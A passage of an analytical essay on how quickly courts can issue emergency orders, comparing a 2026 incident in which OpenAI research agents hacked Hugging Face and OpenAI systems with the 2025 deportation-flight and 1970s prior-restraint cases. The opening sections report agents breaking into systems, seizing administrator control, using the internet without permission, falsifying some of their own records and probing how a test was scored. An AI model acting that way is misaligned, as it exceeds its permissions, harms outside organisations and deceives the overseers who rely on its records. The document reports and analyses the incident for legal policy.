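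On Sunday, July 19, at 12:03, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Agents in later test runs were breaking into those systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them while responding to the break-in, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported only that an AI agent was responsible. OpenAI admitted its part on July 21 in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident* (2026).

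OpenAI therefore took seven days from the end of the attack to discover that its agents had done it, and one more day to tell the public. The discovery might easily have taken longer, because the alert on July 19 concerned activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have traced the attack themselves.

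### The warnings before July 11

An order could have prevented the break-in only if a judge had issued it before July 11, and OpenAI had some warning by then. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing an internal service, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

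A plaintiff would have had 14 days to get an order after the June 27 alert, and only six after the July 5 alert. Either could be enough for a temporary restraining order. But nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the alerts. The company described the events behind them publicly at the Black Hat talk, a month after the July 5 alert. According to OpenAI, even the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how significant the agents' communication with each other was.

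An employee who had gone to a lawyer on July 5 would also have had a weak case. The evidence showed damage to OpenAI's own systems, but a judge would have wanted proof that someone else was likely to suffer irreparable harm. A plaintiff in *AI 2027* would have a similar problem.

### Who could have sued on July 20

July 20 was the first day anyone outside OpenAI could have named it as a defendant with good evidence, and only Hugging Face could have done so. Before then, Hugging Face could perhaps have sued an unnamed defendant, but no order could have bound OpenAI without notice, and OpenAI did not yet know it was the attacker. By July 20, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, the matching credentials and OpenAI's account of its findings. It had used AI to analyze the log in hours, a job it said would usually take days, so it could probably have prepared sworn statements quickly.

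Hugging Face would also have had standing, which requires a legally recognized stake in the case, usually a personal injury. Its legal claim is less certain. Federal law lets the victim of a computer break-in seek an injunction (18 U.S.C. § 1030(g)), but the unauthorized access generally has to be intentional, and OpenAI maintains that nobody there intended the attack. A judge applying *Winter* might therefore have doubted that Hugging Face was likely to win. Hugging Face chose instead to investigate the incident with OpenAI.

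Other plaintiffs could have used OpenAI's public admission from July 21. A state attorney general could have sued under state law, and the federal government could have sued without posting security. A member of the public who feared the next incident would have had trouble showing a personal injury. But the number of organizations with a possible injury of their own later grew. On July 28 OpenAI said the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. By October 23 it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

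### What an order could still have done

By July 20 the attack had been over for a week, so a judge could only have tried to prevent another one. There was some reason to hurry, because agents had been breaking into OpenAI's systems on July 19 and the research model mainly responsible was still in use.

OpenAI was already acting, though. It blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down by July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A judge who ruled within hours could have forced these steps a few days sooner, but one who took three days would have ruled after OpenAI had finished most of them. Even then, an order would have put OpenAI at risk of contempt if it restarted the models.

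An order in July might not have prevented the next incident. In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI had spent the intervening weeks strengthening its controls, so an order to do only that would probably have led to the same result. An order to keep the most capable models off until outsiders had tested those controls might have worked better, but it would have burdened OpenAI far more, and the company would certainly have appealed. A TRO would also have expired long before September. If someone had asked for a preliminary injunction on July 21 and the judge had taken the federal average of about two months, the ruling would have come almost exactly when the September incident happened.

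### How the evidence changed

A judge who acted in July would have relied mostly on OpenAI's first account, and some important details later changed. On July 21 OpenAI described one of the models involved as a "pre-release model", which a judge could easily have taken to mean an upcoming product. A week later it explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release, so an order written in between might have covered the wrong model.

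The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. Both companies initially thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers, but METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored. This change matters less for an emergency order, since the break-in was unauthorized either way, but it could affect which tests a judge would want to stop.

Independent evidence arrived on August 26, 37 days after OpenAI discovered its role. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, starting on July 29. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. This was too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent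 of the records the team checked, though only on a small scale. A court that ordered OpenAI to hand over the same records would face both problems, probably with less technical help.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, which ended on July 13, and could remove nonpublic information from the published version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR did not examine OpenAI's response to the incident or check OpenAI's own report. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A judge considering a temporary restraining order could not wait nearly that long, and would have to decide on partial evidence or order a narrower inquiry first.

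### The pauses and the lawsuits

After the incident, OpenAI stopped or delayed several kinds of work without a court order. It described most of these steps on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, but it resumed some of this work fairly quickly under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI gave no exact dates for the pause, but it was apparently over by August 18.

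On August 7 OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, and it delayed parts of Astra's development. This concern was separate from the break-in, in which Astra had taken no part. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had paused some of its own training by early September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

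After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, from September 20 to October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Date in 2026 | Days after July 20 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | 0 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | 1 | OpenAI tells the public |
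| July 25 | 5 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |
| August 18 | 29 | OpenAI announces the two-week training pause |
| August 26 | 37 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| August 28 | 39 | OpenAI restarts its largest reinforcement-learning run |
| September 20 | 62 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| September 28 | 70 | Florida asks a court to halt frontier development |
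| October 1 | 73 | OpenAI resumes training |
| October 23 | 95 | OpenAI announces that it has resumed |
| November 12 | 115 | Nonprofits file their own suit |

When Florida filed its motion, the two-week pause was over and the largest run had resumed a month earlier. The September pause was still in force but ended three days later. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models six weeks before the nonprofits sued.

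A voluntary pause makes an emergency order harder to get, because the developer can say that nothing harmful is about to happen. The plaintiff can reply that the developer can restart at any time. OpenAI resumed training and didn't announce it for 22 days, which supports that reply. During that time, a judge who relied on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still on. An order requiring a few days' notice before any restart would have solved this problem without burdening OpenAI much while the pause lasted.

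Most of the delay came before anyone asked a judge to act. Florida filed 69 days after OpenAI's public admission, and in *AI 2027* people lose control between 31 and 91 days after the leak. On that timeline, even a ruling on the day of filing could have been more than a month too late. Part of the wait is understandable because the fullest evidence came out only on August 26, but Florida took another 33 days to file. A judge may reasonably ask why a plaintiff who fears immediate harm waited so long.

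## The deportation flights of 2025: orders within hours

Lawyers for five Venezuelan detainees moved much faster than Florida did. In March 2025 they sued to stop their clients' deportation before it happened, and a federal judge in Washington barred it within nine hours. That evening he also barred the deportation of everyone else in their position, but two planes had already taken off. By the White House's count, reported in Michigan Public's *Judge* (2025), the government sent 137 people to El Salvador under the law in dispute. Most of the planes' passengers apparently ended up in a prison there.

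That law, the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile nation during a declared war or an invasion. On March 14, President Trump signed a proclamation applying the law to members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, but he did not publish it until the next afternoon. The five detainees denied belonging to the gang and argued that the proclamation had no legal basis.

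### March 15, hour by hour

All times are Washington time. Most come from Judge James Boasberg's opinion in *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), written a month after the flights in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The government refused to give him details of the flights, so he relied on flight-tracking data for the takeoff and landing times.

Officials had been moving Venezuelans to a detention center near Harlingen, Texas, since early March. The detainees' lawyers suspected that the president had secretly signed the proclamation, so they sued at 1:12 a.m. on Saturday, March 15, then asked for a TRO. Boasberg learned at about 8:00 that he had been randomly assigned the case. Less than an hour later, the lawyers told his staff that at least one of the five detainees was reportedly on a plane. At 9:40, without having heard from the government, he issued a TRO that protected the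 five for 14 days.

This first order worked. A government lawyer confirmed by email that the agencies had received it, and guards took several of the five off the planes. According to a sworn statement filed later in the case, a guard told one of them that he had "just won the lottery".

At 10:15 the lawyers asked Boasberg to protect everyone the proclamation might cover. The government wanted to wait until Monday and did not answer when the lawyers asked whether it would hold the flights until then. Shortly after 11:00, Boasberg set a hearing for 5:00 p.m. The White House published the proclamation at 3:53, and at about 4:15 the lawyers warned Boasberg that two flights were due to leave Harlingen that afternoon.

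| Time | In court | The two planes |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 p.m. | The hearing opens. The government's lawyer does not know whether it plans any deportations in the next 24 or 48 hours | In Harlingen |
| 5:22 | Boasberg adjourns until 6:00 so that the lawyer can find out | In Harlingen |
| 5:25 and 5:45 | Recess | Take off |
| After 6:00 | The lawyer has no flight details to share, even after Boasberg disconnects the public phone line | In the air |
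| About 6:45 | Boasberg bars deportations under the proclamation and says that anyone on a plane must be returned | In the air, and outside US airspace according to the government |
| 7:25 | He issues a written order against "removing" members of the group | In the air |
| 7:37 and 8:10 | No hearing | Land in Honduras |
| 8:37 | The government files notice that it will appeal | On the ground in Honduras |
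| 12:10 and 12:18 a.m. | No hearing | Land in El Salvador |
| 1:07 | The government asks the appeals court for a stay | In El Salvador |

A third plane left Harlingen at 7:36 p.m., after the written order, but the government says it was deporting everyone aboard under other laws.

Boasberg took eight and a half hours to rule on the request to protect the whole group, and the planes left in the last 80 minutes. He could have ordered the government to keep every plane on the ground until the hearing ended, either at 11:00 a.m. or at 5:22 p.m. before he adjourned. Either order would have delayed the government by a few hours. He had reasons for caution in the morning, because the proclamation was still unpublished and he had not decided whether the five could represent the others. Those reasons were much weaker by 5:22. A judge who hears that a developer is about to publish a model's weights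 would face the same choice, and could order the company to wait until the hearing is over.

Even so, the order came early enough to matter. The planes landed in El Salvador almost five hours after the written order, and American officials had custody of the passengers until then. Two passengers swore that nine people flew back to the United States because El Salvador would not accept women or Central Americans, so returning people was evidently possible.

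### From the trial court to the Supreme Court in 23 days

On March 24 Boasberg refused to lift his two temporary restraining orders. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to stay them on March 26. Boasberg extended them on March 28, and the government applied to the Supreme Court that day, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. J.G.G* (2025). The justices ruled 5–4 for the government on April 7, ten days after the application and 23 days after Boasberg issued the orders. He had planned the preliminary-injunction hearing for April 8.

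In *Trump v. J. G. G.* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled for the government on the question of where to sue. The majority held that the detainees had to use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging a detention, and had to file in the district where they were held, which was in Texas. The majority did not decide whether the president could use the 1798 law against a gang.

All nine justices agreed that the government must notify people before deporting them under the Act, early enough for them to ask a court to stop it. That right would have stopped the March flights, but the same ruling ended the order protecting the detainees because they had sued in the wrong court. Someone who sues an AI developer in the wrong court could also lose an order, even with a strong case, and would have to start again elsewhere while the developer carried on.

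### The overnight order of April 18 to 19

The detainees' lawyers, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), started again in Texas. A federal judge there refused a TRO on April 17 in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*. Hours later, according to the detainees, officials served them notices saying they would leave "tonight or tomorrow". The Supreme Court's opinion in the case gives the lawyers' next steps in Central time. They asked for an emergency TRO at 12:34 a.m. on April 18. At 12:48 p.m. they asked the judge to rule or hold a conference by 1:30 p.m. At 3:02 p.m. they appealed, treating his silence as a refusal.

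They applied to the Supreme Court the same day. They also went back to Boasberg and asked him to require 30 days' notice before any deportation from the Texas facility (ACLU of D.C., 2025). That request was unlikely to succeed after the ruling of April 7, but it gave them one more judge who might act in time.

Buses carrying detainees left the facility at around 5:35 p.m. and later turned back. The ACLU (2025) told the Supreme Court that they presumably turned back because of its application. If so, the application had an effect hours before any court issued an order.

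The Supreme Court's one-paragraph order told the government not to remove any member of the group until further notice. Alito (2025), in his dissent in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, which Justice Thomas joined, wrote that the order came shortly after midnight. Arthur (2025), in *SCOTUS Blocks Alien Enemy Act Removals for Tren de Aragua Members*, put it at around 1:00 a.m., presumably Washington time. That would be midnight in Texas, the time from which the Court understood the government to claim the right to begin deportations. The justices therefore acted with almost no time to spare, about nine hours after the lawyers appealed and just under 24 hours after they filed the emergency request in Texas.

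Alito called the order hasty and premature. The justices had not yet received the government's response, and the case was still before the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas. The Regulatory Review's *Access to Justice, Deferred and Denied* (2025) reported that the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal because it thought the lawyers had not given the trial judge enough time.

The majority disagreed on May 16, 27 days after the overnight order. According to Law Week Colorado, it counted the trial judge's inaction as 14 hours and 28 minutes, not the 42 minutes between the lawyers' last request and their deadline. It held that in an emergency that extreme, a judge's silence can amount to refusing an injunction, which the losing side can appeal at once. It also found that about 24 hours' notice was too little. The Court then replaced its overnight order with an injunction that would last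 while the lower courts worked on the case. The injunction covered only deportations under the 1798 law, so the government could again deport the same people under other laws, which it had asked on May 12 to be allowed to do.

Vladeck, in *151. The Supreme Court's (Alien Enemies Act) Patience is Wearing Thin*, reads the May ruling as a sign that the majority had stopped trusting the government's assurances. The events of March 15 probably contributed a lot to that distrust. Some judges thought the Court was asking too much of lower-court judges. Law360's *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025) reported that a Fifth Circuit judge objected to how quickly the Supreme Court expected them to act, using the phrase "Not A Denny's", a reference to the restaurant chain known for staying open all night. The objection was reasonable, because a judge who rules at 3:00 a.m. on one side's papers will sometimes get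 it wrong. But here the worse mistake would have been wrongly refusing to halt deportations, which could have left people in a foreign prison that no American judge controls, while wrongly halting them would only have caused a delay.

### Why the judges could act so fast

In both cases, the lawyers were ready before the emergency began. They attached sworn statements from detainees to the March lawsuit, and in April they could work in four courts in one day because they had already argued most of the same points. A lawyer who first had to learn what an AI model can do would need much longer.

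The plaintiffs were also easy to identify. Each of the five faced deportation that day, so nobody could seriously dispute their standing. But the morning order protected only them, and the government kept preparing to deport the others. To protect them, Boasberg had to treat the detainees as a class, which lets a few members sue on behalf of the whole group. In April the Supreme Court protected such a class before any court had formally approved it. People who fear a catastrophe from AI would have more trouble showing standing, because the risk falls on everyone.

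Another advantage was that the harm depended on a physical act about to happen. Boasberg needed to know only whether planes were leaving and who was on them, though he still couldn't get an answer. He didn't have to understand the technology of flight or forecast anything beyond that evening. The nearest AI equivalent would be publishing a model's weights, which happens at a particular time. If a training run slowly made a model more dangerous, a judge would have no such definite act to stop.

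Finally, a judge was available on a weekend. Boasberg's staff kept an email thread open with both sides all day, and he answered one question about the first order in nine minutes. Yet he didn't learn he had the case until almost seven hours after the 1:12 a.m. filing, and that delay was most of the time it took to get the first TRO. By comparison, the thieves in *AI 2027* finish copying Agent-2's weights in under two hours.

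### What "removing" meant

The government says it obeyed. Its main argument was that the written order barred only "removing" people, which it took to mean flying them out of the country. Both planes had left US airspace before Boasberg spoke at 6:45 p.m., so on this reading the removals were already complete, and handing the passengers to El Salvador did not violate the order. The government's lawyers added that a judge's spoken statements are not injunctions, that the written order gave no reasons, and that the president's constitutional powers governed what happened abroad. After April 7 they also asked how anyone could be in contempt of an order that the Supreme Court had vacated.

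Boasberg rejected all of these arguments. He wrote that the whole hearing had been about keeping people out of a Salvadoran prison, so anyone listening knew that "removing" included handing them over. Early in the hearing he had told the government's lawyer that he expected any of the five named plaintiffs on a plane to come back after it landed in El Salvador, and the lawyer did not object. Five days before the flights, government lawyers had argued in another case that a removal is complete only when the person lawfully enters another country. The government's lawyer at the hearing later confirmed that he had understood the spoken instruction and passed it on.

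Boasberg also relied on an old rule that people must obey a court order, even a mistaken one, until the court lifts it. The government could have kept the passengers in its custody while it appealed. If spoken orders did not count, he wrote, a defendant could hurry to finish the forbidden act while the judge was still writing the order.

The government's reading is not absurd if one looks only at the written order, which did not mention transferring anyone to another country's custody or repeat the instruction to bring people back. Boasberg had also said during the hearing that he was not sure what he could do once people were out of the country. He says he was agreeing with a point about custody, and the rest of the exchange makes that plausible. The government's reading is much harder to reconcile with what he said at 6:45. Adding a few words to the written order, such as "or transferring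 them to a foreign government", would have prevented most of the argument. An order forbidding a developer to "release" a model could leave a similar gap if the developer has already sent the weights to a business partner and the judge wants to keep the partner from publishing them.

### Eighteen months of contempt proceedings

Judges use civil contempt to make someone obey an order, usually through fines or jail that end once the person complies. They use criminal contempt to punish past disobedience. A federal conviction for criminal contempt requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the order was clear and reasonably specific, that the defendant violated it, and that the violation was willful.

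On April 16, 2025, Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt, which is a preliminary finding. He gave the government a week to respond. It could correct the violation, for instance by taking back custody of the deported people so that they could challenge their deportation, without having to fly them home or release them. Otherwise it had to name the officials who had decided not to stop the handover. He would then ask the government to prosecute the case and, if it declined, appoint an outside lawyer to do so.

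The appeals court stopped him two days later. Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry* (2026) covers most of what followed, and the table gives times in days from the March 15 order.

| Date | Days after the order | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2025 | 32 | Boasberg finds probable cause |
| April 18 | 34 | A D.C. Circuit panel halts the proceedings with an administrative stay |
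| August 8 | 146 | The panel throws out the probable-cause order |
| November 14 | 244 | The full court leaves that ruling in place, but most of its judges say Boasberg may continue |
| November 19 | 249 | He resumes the inquiry |
| December 8 | 268 | He orders one current and one former government lawyer to testify |
| December 12 | 272 | The government returns to the D.C. Circuit, which pauses the inquiry again |
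| April 14, 2026 | 395 | A panel orders him to end the inquiry |
| September 29, 2026 | 563 | The full court hears arguments |

An administrative stay is supposed to be brief, but this one lasted 112 days. During the inquiry, the government said that Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had decided to go ahead with the transfers.

The April 2026 panel split 2–1. Judges Neomi Rao and Justin Walker held that the TRO had not clearly barred the transfer of custody, so breaking it could not be a crime. *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials* (Cole, 2026) reports that they gave weight to the difference between what Boasberg said in court and what he wrote afterwards. The two judges also objected to a judge investigating the executive branch's decisions on national security and diplomacy. Judge Michelle Childs dissented, arguing that an appeals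 court should not intervene so forcefully at such an early stage.

When the full court heard the case in September, the Justice Department argued that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job. News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026) reported that most of the judges seemed inclined to let the inquiry continue. Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reported that the judges did not say when they would rule. Eighteen months after the flights, the court had still not decided whether Boasberg could investigate, and no court had punished anyone.

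Contempt proceedings can move much faster when the facts are simple and the defendant can still obey. RadarOnline's *Trump's ICE Caught Defying Federal Judge* (2026), a tabloid report based on court papers, describes immigration officers who freed a man under a court order on October 27, 2026, and rearrested him moments later. Judge Charlotte Sweeney held officials in contempt 22 days later, on November 18, but imposed no further penalty because they had already abandoned the practice.

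A private AI developer could not claim the executive branch's independence from judges, so contempt proceedings against it would probably go faster than Boasberg's. If the developer did defense work, the government might still try to keep the evidence secret, as it did with the flight details. Daily fines could push the company to stop an ongoing training run, but if it had already published the weights, a judge could only punish the company.

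## The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article: courts asked to stop dangerous information

Nobody can recall information once strangers have copied it, whereas the United States could have brought the deported passengers back from El Salvador. The federal government therefore went to court twice in the 1970s to stop a publication. In 1971 it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court 15 days after the first court order. In 1979 it sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It won a temporary restraining order a day later and kept the article out of print for about six months, until other people published similar information.

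Lawyers call this kind of order a prior restraint because it prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press, makes such orders very hard to get. Courts presume they are unconstitutional, and a government that wants one must justify it. The best-known exception comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court wrote that a government at war could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

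### The Pentagon Papers, June 1971

In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a study of how the United States had become involved in Vietnam. Thirty-six people worked on it for more than a year and produced 47 volumes totaling about 7,000 pages, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion*. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department economist disillusioned with the war, copied the study, which became known as the Pentagon Papers. The New York Times spent at least three months examining a copy in secret and published its first article on Sunday, June 13, 1971. The government protested by telegram on Monday. It obtained an order against the newspaper on Tuesday, June 15, according to *The Secret That Exploded*, an entry in an online calendar of civil-liberties history.

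The Washington Post also had parts of the study, so the government sued it separately in Washington. Most of the times in the table come from Justice Harlan's Supreme Court dissent in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971).

| Date in June 1971 | Days after the TRO | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 15 | 0 | A judge in New York bars the Times from publishing more |
| June 18 | 3 | Judge Gurfein hears the Times case |
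| June 19 | 4 | He refuses an injunction |
| June 21 | 6 | Judge Gesell hears the Post case from 8 a.m. and refuses an injunction shortly before 5 p.m. |
| June 22 | 7 | Appeals courts in New York and Washington hear the two cases |
| June 23 | 8 | The New York court sends the Times case back for more hearings; the Washington court rules for the Post |
| June 24 | 9 | The Times applies to the Supreme Court at about 11 a.m., the government at about 7:15 p.m. |
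| June 25 | 10 | The justices set a hearing for the next morning and keep the restraints in force |
| June 26 | 11 | The briefs arrive less than two hours before the 11 a.m. argument |
| June 30 | 15 | The justices rule 6–3 for the newspapers |

Both trial judges ruled for the newspapers, but higher courts kept the restraints in place during the appeals. The government therefore kept the Times from publishing the papers for 15 days, even though it lost in four of the five courts that heard the cases. That would have been enough for a plaintiff who needed only a short delay. In an AI crisis that left only a few weeks to act, the restraints in force during an appeal could matter more than the final ruling.

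### What the dissenters said about the haste

The three dissenters thought the courts had moved too fast to know what they were deciding. Chief Justice Burger wrote that no judge at any level knew all the facts, and that the lawyers, who had been working around the clock, often could not answer the justices' questions about the documents. Justice Harlan called the Court "almost irresponsibly feverish". He listed seven questions it should have considered, including whether disclosing any of these particular documents would seriously harm national security. Justice Blackmun complained that the judges in New York had not yet examined the basic material when the case reached the Supreme Court.

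All three dissenters would have sent the Times case back to the trial judge and kept the most sensitive documents out of print in the meantime. Burger would have told the judge to put the case ahead of all other business, but would not have set a deadline. He and Blackmun also criticized the Times for taking months to prepare its articles and then treating every day of delay as a violation of the public's right to know.

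They were right about the evidence. But giving the judges more time would have kept the newspapers under restraint longer, after two trial judges had already found the government's case too weak. Justice Brennan, in the majority, thought even the first short order was unconstitutional because, in his view, a court could not silence a newspaper merely to give itself time to examine the government's claim.

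The majority could rule without knowing everything because the government had the burden of proof. If the record did not show grave harm, the government lost. A court with only two weeks will often have to decide on incomplete evidence, and the result then depends on which side has the burden of proof. Someone who wants to stop a training run would usually have that burden, as the government did in 1971.

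The justices did not agree on how much proof would be enough. Brennan required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Justice Stewart's test was whether disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people. He believed the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that any of them met that test. Justice White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he still voted for the newspapers, partly because Congress had passed no law authorizing such an injunction.

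White also doubted that an order would work, because the newspapers had already printed some of the material and many unauthorized people had access to the rest. Events supported him while the case was under way, as the government needed a new order for every newspaper that obtained a copy. One judge restrained the Boston Globe on June 22, and another restrained the St. Louis Post-Dispatch on June 26.

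### The hydrogen bomb article, March 1979

The government had more warning eight years later, because The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, sent it an article on the design of a hydrogen bomb before publication. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had spent about six months working out the design from public sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. He and the magazine's editors wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons protected the government from debate more than it protected the country. The article was only 3,350 words long, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

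According to the findings that Judge Warren (1979) attached to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the Energy Department received the article on February 27 with a letter asking it to check the technical details. On March 1 the department's chief lawyer asked the editors not to publish, and the next day an official offered to help them rewrite the secret parts. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a temporary restraining order. The government sued on March 8.

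The only federal judge in Madison, where the magazine had its office, withdrew from the case on March 9 because he was a friend of the magazine. Judge Robert Warren of Milwaukee took over, heard both sides and issued the TRO the same day. He scheduled the preliminary-injunction hearing for a week later, then moved it to March 26 because both sides wanted more time to collect affidavits (sworn written statements).

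In this case the government had the kind of statute that White had looked for in 1971. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to disclose "restricted data", which includes the design of nuclear weapons, if they have reason to believe that disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It also allows the government to seek an injunction. James Goodale, the Times's chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, examined the government's argument in *'Born Classified'* (1979), a column published three days before the ruling. By his account, the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. Facts about bomb design were secret from the moment someone thought of them, even if that person worked only from library books.

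### The scientists on each side

Warren decided the case on affidavits and the lawyers' arguments, without questioning any expert in court. The government's most impressive witness was Hans Bethe, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics and written about the hydrogen bomb himself. Bethe swore that much of the article described the weapon's essential design and operation. He did not believe that these ideas appeared in public literature or that scientists outside the weapons programs knew them. The Secretaries of State and Defense added that publication would help more countries get the bomb.

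One of the plaintiff's witnesses began by admitting to having no scientific training, according to excerpts in Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive*.

Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore on the magazine's behalf that any competent physicist could work out the same design from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Postol had also drawn on one of Bethe's own published articles. The magazine at first had no expert who had designed such weapons. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, then became its star witness, according to Morland in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*.

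Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that it would only add more opinions to those he had. This was probably a mistake. The main factual dispute, on which Bethe and Postol contradicted each other, was whether the key ideas were already public. Two or three neutral physicists with security clearances could have searched the literature for those ideas. Without such help, Warren had to choose between eminent witnesses, and he seems to have given considerable weight to Bethe's reputation.

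### How Warren weighed the two possible mistakes

Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from designs that don't work, though he did not consider it a set of instructions. A country would still need advanced industry and a group of talented scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a simple point about chain reactions, and nobody caught the mistake for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. The magazine's side argued that others would get it sooner or later. Warren replied that delay can be valuable in itself, as when Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War.

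He then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He called this a "disparity of risk" and ruled for the government.

This reasoning is attractive when only one of the two mistakes is permanent, but it is weak because Warren compared how bad each mistake would be without estimating how likely it was. If wrongly allowing a publication would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, a judge who looked only at expected harm would forbid it whenever the chance of disaster was more than about 1 in 1,000. If it would be a million times as bad, a chance of about one in a million would be enough. A plaintiff who predicted the end of the world could then win almost any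 case with very little evidence.

Warren tried to avoid this by finding that the harm would be direct and immediate, as Stewart's test required. That finding is hard to reconcile with his own account of how much a country would still have to do before it had a bomb. The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk that more countries would get the weapon, or get it sooner. Brennan would have rejected that claim as conjecture.

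The better argument for the injunction is that it restricted the magazine fairly little. The government wanted to remove only the technical passages, and Warren saw no reason why readers needed them to debate nuclear policy. Morland disagreed because he thought people could not judge official secrecy without seeing what it hid. Even so, an order that forbids a few paragraphs needs less justification than one that forbids a whole article. Since *Winter*, a federal judge must also find that irreparable harm is likely.

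The Federation of American Scientists had warned Warren that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering, and had urged a settlement outside court. Warren was uneasy enough to propose one on March 26, in which a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge would report within ten days on what to cut. He gave both sides until 2:00 p.m. to accept. The TRO was due to expire at 5:00, and the magazine's May issue went to press that day. Papers Past's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from the time, says the injunction came after this last-minute plea failed. Warren issued it that same day, 18 days after the government sued.

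### Why the appeal took so long

The magazine could have asked for a quick appeal but did not. Its lawyers waited two weeks to file a notice of appeal, according to the Supreme Court ruling on FindLaw, and did not properly ask the appeals court in Chicago to hurry until June 15. By then the magazine had been under the injunction for 81 days.

In the meantime they tried to persuade Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. An ACLU researcher had found a government report with details of hydrogen bomb design on the library shelves at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Warren heard the argument in closed court on June 12. He rejected it three days later, because officials had declassified the report by mistake and he did not think their error had made the information public.

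The appeals court refused part of the request for speed and set a hearing for September 10. Morland and the editors then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to order a faster appeal. The Court refused on July 2 in *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979). It reasoned that Morland and the editors had given up any right they might have had to a fast appeal by taking nearly three months over their own brief. The Volokh Conspiracy still cites the case as a warning to anyone under an order restricting speech to seek review at once, since courts will usually act quickly for those who do.

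The justices worked through a weekend in 1971 because the Times and the government each applied within about a day of losing. A frontier developer losing money on idle chips would appeal quickly, more like the Times than The Progressive. A plaintiff who won an order against the developer should expect to defend that order in a higher court within days.

### How outsiders ended the case

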